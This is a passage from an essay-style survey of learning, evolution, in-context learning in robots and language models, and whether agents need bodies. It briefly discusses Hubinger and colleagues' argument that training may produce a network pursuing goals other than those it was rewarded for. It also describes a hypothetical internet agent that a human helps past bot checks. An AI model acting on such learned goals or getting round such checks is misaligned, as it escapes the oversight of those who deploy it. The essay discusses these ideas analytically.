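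Within those ten generations, the time the best creatures needed to reach a fixed standard of performance fell by half. In one lineage on flat ground, an eighth-generation creature performed twice as well after training as its first-generation ancestor, and needed only a fifth of the time to match the ancestor's final performance. Gupta and colleagues measured fitness only at the end of training, so they hadn't selected for fast learning.

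They suggest that stable, energy-efficient bodies made it easier to learn quickly and reach good final performance. Like the passive walker, such bodies rely on physics for some of what a controller would otherwise have to do. The more efficient bodies did learn faster and perform better, and they weren't simply lighter, since average body mass rose over the generations. But these are correlations. Showing that efficiency was the cause would require changing a body's efficiency while keeping the rest of it as similar as possible.

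The best bodies also helped with tasks that their ancestors had never faced. For each environment, Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies across three runs and trained new networks for them on eight tests, such as climbing a slope or moving a ball. Bodies that had evolved with varied ground and a box did better than those from flat ground on seven of the eight tests. With a fifth of the training, their advantage was larger and held on all eight. A body can therefore help with learning in general, not just with one way of walking.

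Gupta and colleagues call their result a morphological Baldwin effect, meaning one that concerns bodies. The name is reasonable if the Baldwin effect includes any case in which the results of learning guide evolution. Unlike in Ackley and Littman's long run, however, no behaviour could become inborn, because every creature, even in the last generation, started with a random network and had to learn to walk.

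*The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems* (2021) did allow that comparison. Its simulated robots inherited both a body and a controller, then had a period of "infant" learning. Robots that learned needed fewer generations to reach a given level of performance than robots that didn't, and they evolved different bodies, even though learning changed only the controllers. The gap between a robot's performance before and after learning grew over the generations, whereas we would expect it to shrink if instinct were taking over from learning. One plausible reason is that a mutated body often doesn't match its inherited controller, so the ability to readjust stays useful as long as bodies keep changing.

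Gupta and colleagues' figures also combine two possible advantages of a better body, faster learning and a higher final level of performance. *Shaping the Evolutionary Dynamics of Robot Morphology via Adaptive Control Learning* (2026) calls measuring a body's contribution an open problem and proposes using each learning curve to estimate the two separately. *How morphological development can guide evolution* (2017) considers whether changes in a creature's body during its life can also guide evolution, much as learning does.

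### How learning can slow evolution

Learning can also hinder evolution by making good genes harder to select. Suppose that one creature is born choosing edible plants 60% of the time and another 90% of the time. Without learning, the second eats 50% more edible plants. If both improve steadily to 95% during the first tenth of their lives, the second eats less than 2% more over its whole life. Researchers call this the hiding effect, because learning hides genetic differences from selection.

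Hinton and Nowlan's creatures show the opposite. Without learning, almost all of them were equally unfit, and learning revealed which had promising genes. Whether learning speeds up evolution therefore depends on whether it widens or narrows relative differences in fitness. *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026), a study of evolved chess programs, reports mathematical work predicting that the ability to adapt usually narrows differences between individuals.

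Learning also has direct disadvantages, and Turney lists several. A young animal may die while it is still learning to defend itself. Experiments use energy and can be dangerous, as when an animal tests whether a snake bites. Learning depends on having the right experiences, so an unlucky individual may never acquire a skill that instinct would have supplied.

Turney adds that learning and evolution can favour different things. Animals can't tell whether an act will increase their number of descendants, so they pursue simpler goals, such as sweet and fatty food. These goals may stop helping them reproduce when circumstances change. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben gave an extreme example in their 2008 paper *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*. Their simulated creatures chose when to mate, and each parent gave a third of its energy to the child. The world had 8,000 edible plants and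 10,000 poisonous ones, and a poisonous plant took away twice as much energy as an edible one supplied.

In experiments by Griffioen and colleagues, a population that evolved without learning died out after about 1,000 time steps. When the creatures also learned from gains and losses of energy, the population lasted much longer but had almost disappeared by step 15,000. The creatures had learned to avoid mating because it used so much energy. They mated about once every 3,000 steps, but their average age was only 1,000 steps. When the researchers replaced the energy penalty for mating with a neutral or positive reward, the population survived. Even a neutral reward made mating attractive, because every other action except eating used energy.

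The first result makes evolution look weaker than it is. Creatures couldn't mate until they were 1,000 steps old, and the oldest were about 365 steps old at the start, so the population without learning had hardly any time to produce a second generation. The learners' early survival isn't very impressive either, because they were no better at choosing plants during the first 1,000 steps and survived largely by learning to do nothing, which saved energy.

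In a second world, eating a poisonous plant took away only as much energy as an edible one supplied, and populations with and without learning both survived. The population without learning was quicker to become good at choosing plants, and it stored more energy. Learning had kept poorly adapted creatures alive, which prevented extinction in the first world but slowed improvement in the second.

The learners that gave up mating are also a problem for the view that an agent's norms come from what it needs to persist. Mating used a third of each parent's energy and did nothing to keep the parent alive, so by that standard avoiding it was a good choice, even though it was disastrous for the population. Natural selection can give creatures a preference for mating, but we can't explain that preference by what each creature needs to survive.

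### When learning pays

A simple example shows when learning is better than instinct. Suppose a creature eats 1,000 berries in its life, and either the red or the blue ones are edible, depending on where it grows up. A learner picks at random for the first 100 and then always chooses correctly, so it eats 950 good berries on average. A creature with an inborn preference for red eats 1,000 good berries where red is edible and none where blue is. If a share s of the young grow up where blue is edible, creatures with this instinct eat an average of 1,000(1 − s) good berries, so learning is better when s is more than 5%.

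Now suppose that each wrong berry has a 1% chance of killing the creature. A learner makes about 50 mistakes, so its chance of surviving them is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Learning then beats instinct only once a little over 40% of the young grow up in blue areas. A small risk of death from each mistake can therefore make instinct better than learning, even when instinct is often wrong.

Learning helps most when conditions differ between lives but stay stable within each one, when lives are long compared with the time needed to learn, and when mistakes do little harm. The learner also needs feedback that matches what is good for it, which the creatures that learned not to mate lacked. In an unchanging world, learning can still help evolution find a complicated solution, but instinct may later replace the learning. None of this means that every agent must learn, and some of it explains why evolution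 would eliminate learning.

### What experiments with a built-in unit can show

In the simulations by Ackley and Littman and by Gupta and colleagues, programmers decided in advance that each creature would have one body, one controller and one set of genes. Each creature lived, died or reproduced as a whole. These experiments can show how such creatures behave and when learning benefits them, but not that such creatures are the basic unit of agency, because no other kind of unit could form.

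Biologists have to explain why an organism is a unit of evolution. *Evolutionary Connectionism* examines how a giraffe came to count as one when its cells could compete with one another to leave descendants. Part of the explanation is that every giraffe develops from a single cell, which suppresses differences in reproductive success between its cells. A simulation that copies whole creatures assumes from the start that each creature is a unit.

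A similar problem limits what we can conclude about learning from these experiments. Hinton and Nowlan's creatures could evolve to have more or fewer switches, so the switches that remained are some evidence of the value of learning in that problem. But we can't tell whether Gupta and colleagues' creatures needed to keep learning, because they couldn't evolve to learn less. Griffioen and colleagues suggest testing this by letting evolution switch learning off.

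*Neuroevolution Arena* (2026) divides some of its creatures' networks into a layer that evolves and a layer that learns, but notes that this division doesn't by itself demonstrate a Baldwin effect. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) points out that several earlier models of brain evolution copied learned weights directly from one generation to the next. This is Lamarckian inheritance, so faster improvement in those models isn't evidence for Baldwin's mechanism.

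A fairer test of whether a body with a single learning controller is a natural unit would start with parts that could join, separate and reproduce alone or together. If such bodies regularly emerged and outcompeted looser groups, the evidence for a natural unit would be much stronger. This would still be better evidence about evolution than about agency, because selection can act on things that aren't agents. For example, it can favour one stretch of DNA over another, though neither senses anything or acts toward a goal.

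## Can an agent learn while its network stays fixed?

Most of the simulated creatures that learned did so by changing their networks' weights, but a network with fixed weights can also behave differently when its internal activity changes. In a recurrent network, neurons send signals back to themselves and to each other, so activity from an earlier moment can persist and affect the next action.

### A robot that remembers which way to turn

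In 1994 Brian Yamauchi and Randall Beer evolved small recurrent networks that learned short sequences of ones and zeros while their connections stayed fixed. In 2007 Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved fixed-weight circuits that had to learn which smell went with edible food, a task closer to an animal's life.

Blynel, in *Evolving Reinforcement Learning-Like Abilities for Robots*, gave a network of this kind a simulated wheeled robot to control. The robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, with a reward zone in either the left or the right arm. It has proximity sensors for the walls and a floor sensor that switches on in the reward zone. Each of its six neurons has a state γ, which changes according to

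τ dγ/dt = −γ + (weighted activity of all the neurons) + (weighted sensor readings),

where a larger τ makes the neuron respond more slowly. Evolution sets the 66 weights, and nothing alters them afterwards.

The reward stayed in the same arm for five trials, and the network kept its activity from one trial to the next. In the first trial, the robot had time to explore both arms. In the other four it had half as long, and a poison zone in the wrong arm would kill it, so it had to remember where the reward was. Blynel then reset all neurons to zero and started another set of five trials. In 6 of 10 evolutionary runs, the best robot succeeded in all 20 of its trials.

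One of these robots turned right by default. When the reward was on the left, it searched the maze in the first trial and turned left in the next four. Blynel traced its memory of the reward's location largely to one neuron, whose state at the end of the first trial was 2.11 if the reward was on the right and −1.27 if it was on the left. To test whether this neuron controlled the choice, Blynel set its starting state to 51 values between −2.5 and 2.5. The robot turned left whenever the value was below −0.3 and right whenever it was above −0.1.

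A neuron can hold a value in this way if it excites itself. Suppose that a neuron's activity is A = 1/(1 + e^(1−γ)), that it feeds back to itself with a weight of 5, and that the rest of the network supplies a constant −1.5. The neuron then settles where

γ = 5A − 1.5,

which has two stable solutions, at about −0.8 and 2.8. If a signal from the floor sensor pushes γ above 1, it climbs to 2.8 and stays there after the signal ends. If γ falls below 1, it drops to −0.8. The neuron can therefore store the answer to one yes-or-no question indefinitely.

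Blynel's robot learns very little. Evolution has already prepared it for both possible worlds, so it only has to find out which one it is in. In *Levels of Dynamics and Adaptive Behavior in Evolutionary Neural Controllers*, Blynel and Floreano compared fixed-weight networks with networks whose weights changed during life. Both did about equally well on two tasks, but the networks with changing weights coped better when conditions changed in ways evolution hadn't prepared them for.

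### Training a network to be a learner

Gradient-based training can produce the same kind of learner as evolution, and on a much larger scale. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network on many randomly generated tasks. At each step the network received its last action and the resulting reward, along with the usual observations. It kept its activity through several attempts at the same task and lost it when a new task began. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to raise the total reward over all the attempts. Since early exploration could increase the reward in later attempts, training favoured networks that explored first and then used what they had found.

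One test involved a row of slot machines, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. With 5 machines and 100 pulls, choosing at random won 49.9 times on average. The Gittins index, a mathematical method for such problems, won 78.3 times, and the trained network won 78.7 times with its weights fixed. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, the network won only 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the index. But the same type of network matched the index when Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate the index's choices, so fixed weights can support the better strategy, and the shortfall came from the training method.

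*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, or AdA, which had a simulated body and a harder world. AdA moved around three-dimensional rooms, saw them from its own position and combined objects by rules that it often had to discover. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make a purple cube appear. Trials lasted 10 to 40 seconds, and AdA kept its memory between trials of the same task. On 1,000 tasks that it had not met in training, more trials improved its score in over 80% of cases. In early trials it tried out combinations of objects, and once one worked, it repeated that combination more efficiently.

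On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved from trial to trial about as quickly as human players, although some players complained of lag. To do this, AdA first needed 100 billion steps of training on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. It could not solve a task that required using one object to move another, though humans could. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world.

### Learning from a prompt

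Large language models acquired a similar ability without being trained specifically for it. In 2020 Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, such as pairs of English and French words, which is called in-context learning. The model stores internal activity for each earlier word. A mechanism called attention then compares the current word with the earlier ones and combines what is stored about them.

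In some simple cases, attention does exactly what a change in weights would do. Suppose a model with one weight w predicts y = wx, starts at w = 0 and sees two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4). One step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.2, gives

w = 0.2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2,

so the model predicts 6 for x = 3. A simplified form of attention can leave every weight alone, keep both examples, and weight each y by the product of its x with the new x:

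0.2 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 6.

Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) showed that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can learn to carry out gradient descent on examples in their input, with their own weights fixed, when trained on simple regression problems. An observer who sees only inputs and outputs may therefore be unable to tell whether a system has changed its weights or used its memory. The result depends on simplified attention and simple tasks, so it doesn't establish that large language models learn from prompts by gradient descent.

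Connectionists have usually called lasting changes in weights "learning" and changes in activity "memory". This convention is useful for describing mechanisms, but it is a poor test of whether an individual has learned. If a rat remembers where the food is, we can say that it has learned this without examining its synapses. *Adaptive behavior with stable synapses* (Capone and Falorsi, 2026) discusses evidence that animals and people sometimes adapt to errors or instructions too quickly for changes in synapses to explain it.

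A better objection to calling in-context change "learning" is that it may not last. AdA loses its memory when an episode ends, and a language model keeps nothing from a conversation unless other software saves it. If lifetime learning means lasting change, what AdA learns lasts only a few minutes, and whether that is long enough depends on what we count as its lifetime.

### Four places to keep experience

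A deployed system can store what has happened to it in four places:

| Store | What experience changes | When the change normally disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | connection strengths in the network | when someone resets or replaces the weights |
| Activity or context | internal activity and the text or images in the input | at the end of an episode or conversation |
| External memory | files and records that the system can look up | when the system or a person deletes them |
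| Harness | the instructions, tools and code that run the model | when the system or a person edits them again |

In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported on π*0.6, a robot model that improves from its own attempts at tasks such as making espresso and folding laundry. Robots do the work, people sometimes correct them, and a second network estimates how close each moment was to success. The company then retrains the model's weights to favour actions that improved this estimate. On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. But the learning happens between rounds of work and draws on data from several robots, so it isn't quite one individual learning from its own life.

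Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues (2026), in *RoboTTT*, let a robot change some of its weights while it works. Most of the network stays frozen, but small networks inside it have "fast weights" W that change at every time step:

W_t = W_(t−1) − η∇L.

L is the small network's error in recalling one encoding of the current input when given another, ∇L is the direction in which that error grows fastest, and η is the step size. Training before deployment determines what the robot encodes and the initial fast weights, so that remembering in this way helps the robot act.

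On three assembly tasks, RoboTTT averaged 79% of the available credit, compared with 42% for the same underlying model given only current input. A version that stored its history in activity, without gradient descent, averaged 56%. After watching one video of a person assembling an unfamiliar circuit, RoboTTT built the circuit correctly in 6 of 10 trials, while the version without gradient descent never did. The trials were few, but the differences are large.

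Experience stored in weights does not always last. RoboTTT's fast weights change during its life, but they return to the same initial values at the start of each attempt, so nothing carries over from the previous one. Attempts at these tasks last between about one and five minutes on average. *Test-Time Training as Residual Memory for Robot Policies* (2026) treats fast weights as a kind of memory. *WAM-TTT* (2026) instead adjusts them to videos of people, then keeps them fixed while the robot acts.

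In *RoboICL*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) controlled robots with GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model whose weights stayed frozen. At each decision, the model receives records of earlier interactions, some from human demonstrations and the others from the robot's current attempt. Each record contains an observation, the action that followed, a report of what the robot actually did, and the resulting observation. On three tasks with a real arm, the average score out of 100 rose from 14.45 without a demonstration to 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three.

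In simulation, Liu and colleagues also varied how much of the context came from the robot's own experience. The robot averaged 80.25 across four tasks when its 24-record context was split evenly between one demonstration and the current attempt, but only 60.75 when the demonstration took up 22 records. It evidently needed information about the effects of its own actions as well as about what an expert would do. Demonstrations could also mislead it. It folded a familiar towel perfectly after three demonstrations but scored only 40 with a larger towel, apparently because it followed the demonstrated movements too closely.

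*RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gave a frozen model an external memory in the form of files where it saves evidence for later. It saves what the task requires, such as where objects were if one may hide another, or how many times it has repeated an action. On a benchmark of 26 tasks that require long memory, this system beat every rival by at least 39%. We can't attribute all of that advantage to the files, because the systems also differed in other ways.

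RoboFoundry also lets the frozen model edit its harness, the software around it. When a task goes wrong, the model attributes the failure to a particular weakness, such as poor planning or not retrieving saved information. It then changes the relevant instructions or skills and tries again. If the change works, the system checks whether a more general version would have helped with similar failures on other tasks, and if so, makes that version permanent.

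On EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 simulated tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's success rate from about 56.9% to 72.7%. On one group of spatial tasks, three successful edits raised the rate from 21.4% to 50%. The system rejected two further edits, and a sixth raised the rate to 78%. The gains extended to unfamiliar tasks. After practising on a quarter of the available tasks, the system succeeded on 78% of 50 new ones in the household suite EB-ALFRED. But the stronger GPT-6 Astra had a relative gain of only 8.5%, compared with 27.8% for GPT-5.5, so some of what the harness learns may compensate for a particular model's weaknesses.

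The line between external memory and the harness isn't sharp, because both can consist of text files. The same file could contain a note that a cup fell, which is a memory, and an instruction to grip cups lower down, which is part of the harness. Both are easier to distinguish from the network, and RoboFoundry's results are strong evidence that a system can make lasting improvements from experience while its network stays fixed.

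### Why engineers usually freeze the weights

One reason engineers don't let a network's weights change all the time is that new learning tends to overwrite old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. For example, training a network that outputs y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ on the input (1, 1) with target 1 can leave both weights at 0.5. If the network then trains on the input (1, 0) with target 0, only w₁ affects the output, so w₁ falls to 0 and w₂ stays at 0.5. The output for (1, 1) is now 0.5 instead of 1. Setting w₁ to 0 and w₂ to 1 would satisfy both examples, but training on the second example alone doesn't change w₂.

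A network can also gradually lose its ability to learn anything new. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues demonstrated this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish between two categories of pictures, such as two kinds of animal. They measured only how well it learned each new task, so forgetting the old ones didn't lower the score. Accuracy still fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the two-thousandth, about what a network without hidden layers achieves. Many of the network's units had stopped responding to any input, and the rest had become less varied. A simulated walking robot had similar trouble when the friction of the floor kept changing.

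Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful units with new random ones. At a replacement rate of 1 in 10,000 per step, for example, it replaces one unit in a layer of 500 every 20 steps. Each new unit starts with no influence on the output, so the replacement does little immediate harm. The method preserved the network's ability to learn throughout their experiments. But it doesn't solve forgetting, because a unit that is useless for the present task may have been essential for an earlier one.

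Researchers have since made progress on forgetting too. In 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large bank of memory slots to a language model and, for each batch of new facts, updated only the slots most specific to them. This reduced the model's score on older questions by 11%, compared with 89% for ordinary retraining with the same amount of new learning. Also in 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's earlier abilities better than training on supplied answers, apparently because it finds solutions closer to what the model already does.

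Physical Intelligence more crudely restarted each round of retraining from the original pretrained model, to stop errors from building up over successive rounds. Fast weights can have a similar problem within a single attempt. *Mem-TTT* (2026) found that when fast weights trained for 4 updates were updated 128 times, the effects of small differences in the starting weights compounded. So a network's weights can change continually, but this requires safeguards that a frozen network doesn't need.

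### A stream of experience or a large education

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that these safeguards are worth developing. They say that systems that learn from human writing will run short of useful data and struggle to go beyond what people already know. They want agents that live in one continuing stream of experience, act in the world and learn from the measurable effects of their actions. For example, a health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months and change its advice based on what helped. Their main evidence is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through its own attempts.

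AlphaProof is good evidence that a system can learn a lot from the results of its own actions, but weaker evidence that it can do so after deployment, because a proof checker can mark millions of attempts quickly and without error. The health assistant could learn only from one user's nights, and a bad week at work could hide the effect of its advice.

The opposing case is that most of what an agent needs to know is the same everywhere, so it makes sense to learn it once, before deployment, from far more data than any individual could gather. Engineers can then test the finished model and give everyone a copy. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2025 that a newborn zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has already provided most of what it needs. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution that keeps a model from having to start with nothing.

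The robot experiments suggest that the two sides disagree less than it seems, because extensive training before deployment is part of what makes later experience useful. RoboTTT updates its fast weights during deployment, but how well this works depends on its pretraining. When Jiang and colleagues lengthened the stretches of experience used in pretraining from 1,000 time steps to 8,000, average task completion rose from 43.9% to 71.5%. AdA needed billions of training tasks before it could learn a new one in a minute. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) argues that a robot can likewise use context only in ways that its training has prepared it for.

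Researchers still disagree about whether later experience has to change the weights. Written notes can probably hold most new facts, such as where a household keeps its cups. They seem much less suited to physical skills, since people don't learn to ride a bicycle by reading about it. RoboFoundry relies on existing skills for the movements themselves, and RoboICL's trouble with the larger towel suggests that examples in the context aren't always enough. Silver and Sutton's case for continual weight change is fairly strong for an agent that has to keep acquiring skills that neither its training nor its designers anticipated, but weak for one that mostly has to learn facts and new combinations of what it can already do.

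### What is a model's lifetime?

By the usual convention, a robot's life begins at deployment. The convention is convenient, but it takes for granted that training comes before life in the way that evolution comes before birth, and researchers disagree about this:

| | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers choose the network's design and learning rule | background conditions | evolution |
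| Training adjusts the weights | evolution | an individual's learning |
| The finished network responds to its context | an individual's learning | thinking and short-term memory |

Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the comparison with evolution influential in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They studied cases where one optimisation process produces a system that is itself an optimiser. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it produced people, who plan, pursue their own goals and often use contraception. Training might likewise produce a network that pursues a goal other than the one it was rewarded for.

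Steven Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), argued that a training run corresponds to one lifetime of learning rather than to evolution. Evolution produced a brain that learns, and the brain then acquired most of its knowledge within one life. In machine learning, people write the learning algorithm, so their code corresponds to the genome. Quintin Pope made a similar argument in 2022 and 2023. In his view, evolution could influence people's goals only indirectly, by shaping how they learn and what they find rewarding, whereas training adjusts the network's connections directly. On this view, the gap between what evolution selected for and what people want is poor evidence about the results of training.

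The amount of information in the genome supports Byrnes and Pope. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, while the brain has something like 100 trillion connections. That is less than one bit for every 10,000 connections, so the genome can't specify them individually. Training, by contrast, sets every weight of a network individually, much as experience adjusts particular synapses.

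The comparison with evolution, however, fits AdA and the networks of Duan and colleagues closely. Their training slowly adjusted the weights over a huge number of short "lives", each starting with a blank memory, and produced a network that could learn. Language models don't fit either comparison neatly. They are trained on more text than any individual could read, and most of it records what people did rather than what the model did. But the trained network isn't like a genome either, since it contains a vast number of particular facts. The two comparisons highlight different features of training, and we can't reliably infer a trained network's goals from either one alone.

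Neither comparison makes training part of one agent's life. Millions of conversations and robots may run on copies of the same trained weights, whereas a childhood belongs to one person. If an agent is a running loop rather than a file of weights, its life begins when the loop starts, and it inherits the results of training. How long that life lasts depends on which stores carry over from one run to the next. In RoboTTT, it lasts for a single attempt at a task. RoboFoundry's agent can last much longer because its experience is stored in files, which its engineers could in principle connect to a newer model. The experience would then outlast the network that acquired it, which is awkward for the view that an agent is its neural network.

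## Can an agent have no body?

An agent that keeps its experience in files and runs on a network that never changes doesn't obviously need a body. Many of the programs now sold as agents read documents, run other programs and answer messages without moving what we would ordinarily call a body. They are embodied only under the loosest definitions, which also apply to a granite outcrop. The claim that agents need bodies is worth discussing for bodies more like a robot's or an animal's, which occupy a place in a real or simulated world.

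People who think an agent needs a body may mean that it needs one to act, to mean something by its words, to be intelligent or to have physical skills. An argument about one of these abilities often fails for the others, because something can have one without another. For example, a bacterium acts without language, and a chess program can win without being able to move a physical piece.

### Words defined by other words

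In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how a symbol could mean anything to the system that uses it, which he called the symbol grounding problem. His example was trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. Harnad thought that someone who already had a language might eventually work out the meanings, as scholars have done with ancient scripts, but someone learning a first language this way would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another. *I, Large Language Model* (2025), published on the Blog of the APA, presents the problem as an extension of John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for manipulating the symbols.

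Harnad's solution was to connect some basic symbols to an ability to pick out things with the senses, and to build the rest from those. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and may then recognise the first zebra she meets. So people can learn most words without direct contact with what the words refer to. Harnad held that full grounding takes a robot that can interact with the things its symbols refer to. But his zebra example mainly requires sorting what one sees, and a system with a fixed camera could do much of that.

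Large language models seem to have escaped from the dictionary without looking outside it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models get around the grounding problem without solving it, because they use text that people have already grounded. Take someone in a situation h, such as wanting to know the colour of snow. Let P_human(h) be the claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable writings, and P_AI(h) the claims that a reader would take from the model's answer. The answer is sound when

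P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it contains no claim that the careful person couldn't have drawn. In their diagram, another arrow runs from people directly to the world and represents experience. The model has no such arrow, so whatever it gets right about snow depends on people who have seen some.

This fairly describes a model that receives only text. In the diagram, the model lacks experience, but a camera could provide some without a body. For example, a model with a camera at a window receives information about today's snow that nobody has written down.

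Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, draws a stronger conclusion from Harnad and Searle. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake, whereas someone who wrongly thinks there is a dog in the yard has. Keshet holds that language models are like the thermometer and that adding images changes little, since studies find that models given images underuse them. He concludes that the models can't bear moral responsibility. Even if he is right, this doesn't rule out agency, because responsibility requires much more. A dog that steals a sausage acts, though few people would hold it morally responsible.

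Symbol grounding is therefore a poor reason for thinking that agents need bodies. A bacterium has no symbols to ground, and a program could successfully pursue a goal using symbols whose meaning comes entirely from us.

### Dreyfus's chair

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). Programmers at the time tried to give computers common sense by writing down facts and rules. Dreyfus replied that every rule needs further rules about when it applies, and that people avoid this regress because they already have bodies, needs and a familiar way of life. To understand what a chair is, for example, one has to know how it fits into human activities, which depends on facts such as people getting tired and their legs bending at the knee. We normally know how to sit without storing these facts as a list.

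Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he criticised. His argument looks weaker against language models, which can explain why someone with a leg in plaster might avoid a bar stool, although they have no bodies and were never given that rule explicitly. Much of the background that Dreyfus thought only a body could supply can be learned from what people write.

He later accepted that neural networks can work without explicit rules, but he doubted that they would generalise as we do unless they had bodies and needs like ours. This version is harder to refute, because it predicts odd failures instead of complete failure. It also leaves intact his argument that a description of how to sit down, however long, isn't the same as the ability to do it.

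### Why language models may fall short of autonomy

Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions of individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity provide the most direct case against bodiless agents. In *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply these conditions to systems such as ChatGPT. They conclude that such a system lacks individuality because its own activity neither produces it nor directly affects it. They also find that it fails the normativity condition because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals, and partly fails the asymmetry condition because it isn't the lasting source of its interaction with the world. They describe it as a kind of talking library that can carry out purposeful tasks without having purposes of its own.

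A harness can run a model in a loop for days and let it write notes and return to them. The model then acts without waiting for someone to type, and what it wrote yesterday affects what it does today. But writing notes doesn't repair its server or pay for the electricity, and its task still comes from somebody else.

The argument seems sound if we accept the conditions, but they require an agent to have a stake in its own continuation, which is different from having a body. In animals that stake comes with a body, but an ordinary walking robot has a body and still fails the conditions. Connecting a language model to the robot wouldn't give the combined system norms of its own. Since the conditions don't require chemistry, a program without a robot-like body could in principle meet them.

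### Thinking without senses

Long before there were computers, philosophers disagreed about whether thought requires the senses. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024) quotes Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image, and cites Aquinas and Hume on the same side. The eleventh-century Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed and floating in a void, seeing nothing and feeling no contact, even between his own limbs. Avicenna thought the man would still be aware that he existed.

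Chalmers argues that thinkers with no senses are possible in principle. Such a thinker could consider itself, do mathematics and logic, and form hypotheses about an outside world, but it couldn't fully understand redness or how to ride a bicycle. He rejects the argument that language models can't think because thought requires senses and they have none, though he doesn't claim that they do think. He also questions whether they lack senses, because text input is arguably a kind of sense and some extended models also receive images.

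Chalmers makes a good case that thought doesn't require a body, but his pure thinker isn't an agent. An agent senses its surroundings and acts on them, and the pure thinker does neither. To become an agent, it would need some input and some output, though the definition doesn't require these to be eyes and hands.

Some accounts of artificial agency allow, more or less openly, for agents without bodies. Butlin has argued that artificial systems trained by reinforcement learning, including those that only play games, meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency as a profile with several dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the world directly, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A program without a body may do badly on direct effects but well on the other dimensions. Chai and Railton (2025),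 in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that come in degrees, including representation, planning and learning, and they don't include having a body. They place a robot vacuum cleaner and a sponge larva near the bottom of the scale.

We need an example to show that the items on the list can exist without a body, because omitting the body from the list isn't enough. Chai and Railton offer AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go from the results of games it played against itself. Each of its moves changes the board it faces next, so it is in a feedback loop with a world. An enactivist will deny that winning is AlphaZero's own goal, but this objection is again about where its goals come from, and giving it a mechanical arm to move the pieces wouldn't answer it.

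### Grounding without embodiment

Ma and Narayanan (2026) extend the argument that a body is unnecessary from agency to intelligence in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define grounding as anything that consistently ties symbols to something outside them, and embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. They count a system as intelligent if it has motivation, can make predictions, understands causes and learns from experience.

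They argue that prediction doesn't need grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistical patterns, but that motivation, understanding causes and learning from experience do. Motivation requires some situations to be better than others. A set of symbols contains no such ranking, so the ranking has to come from outside, for instance from people's ratings of a model's answers. Understanding causes requires acting and observing the results, which a program can do with files. If it deletes a file and another program stops working, it has evidence that the other program depends on that file. Learning from experience requires a source of value and a way of improving, and reinforcement learning in games provides both.

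One gap in this argument is that each property might be possible without a body even if the combination isn't. AlphaZero, for example, learns from experience, but only about its games. Ma and Narayanan try to close the gap by imagining a language agent that has to earn money on the internet. It sells code fixes, writes small programs and compares how much each earns. A human follows its instructions, makes bank transfers and gets it past bot checks, but contributes no ideas.

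Ma and Narayanan's example was plausible when they proposed it and is hardly speculative now. But the human provides a body when the agent needs one, so the agent doesn't entirely do without a body. Ma and Narayanan could reply that a company director also acts through other people, and we don't say that the director borrows their intelligence. That seems right about intelligence, but the comparison also suggests that an agent with no body of its own may still depend on the bodies of others.

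They also answer the objection that computers are physical objects by saying that any suitable machine could run the same computation. A stored policy can indeed run on any suitable machine, but a running agent depends on its particular machine and stops if that machine overheats.

Ma and Narayanan cite the sampling theorem in response to another objection, that digital signals are too coarse to capture reality. By this theorem, one can rebuild a continuous signal exactly from separate samples taken fast enough. A sound with no component above 20,000 cycles per second needs about 40,000 samples per second. So the steps in digital signals aren't the problem. But the theorem only covers signals that someone has recorded, and there are few recordings of, for example, the forces on a person's fingers while opening a jar.

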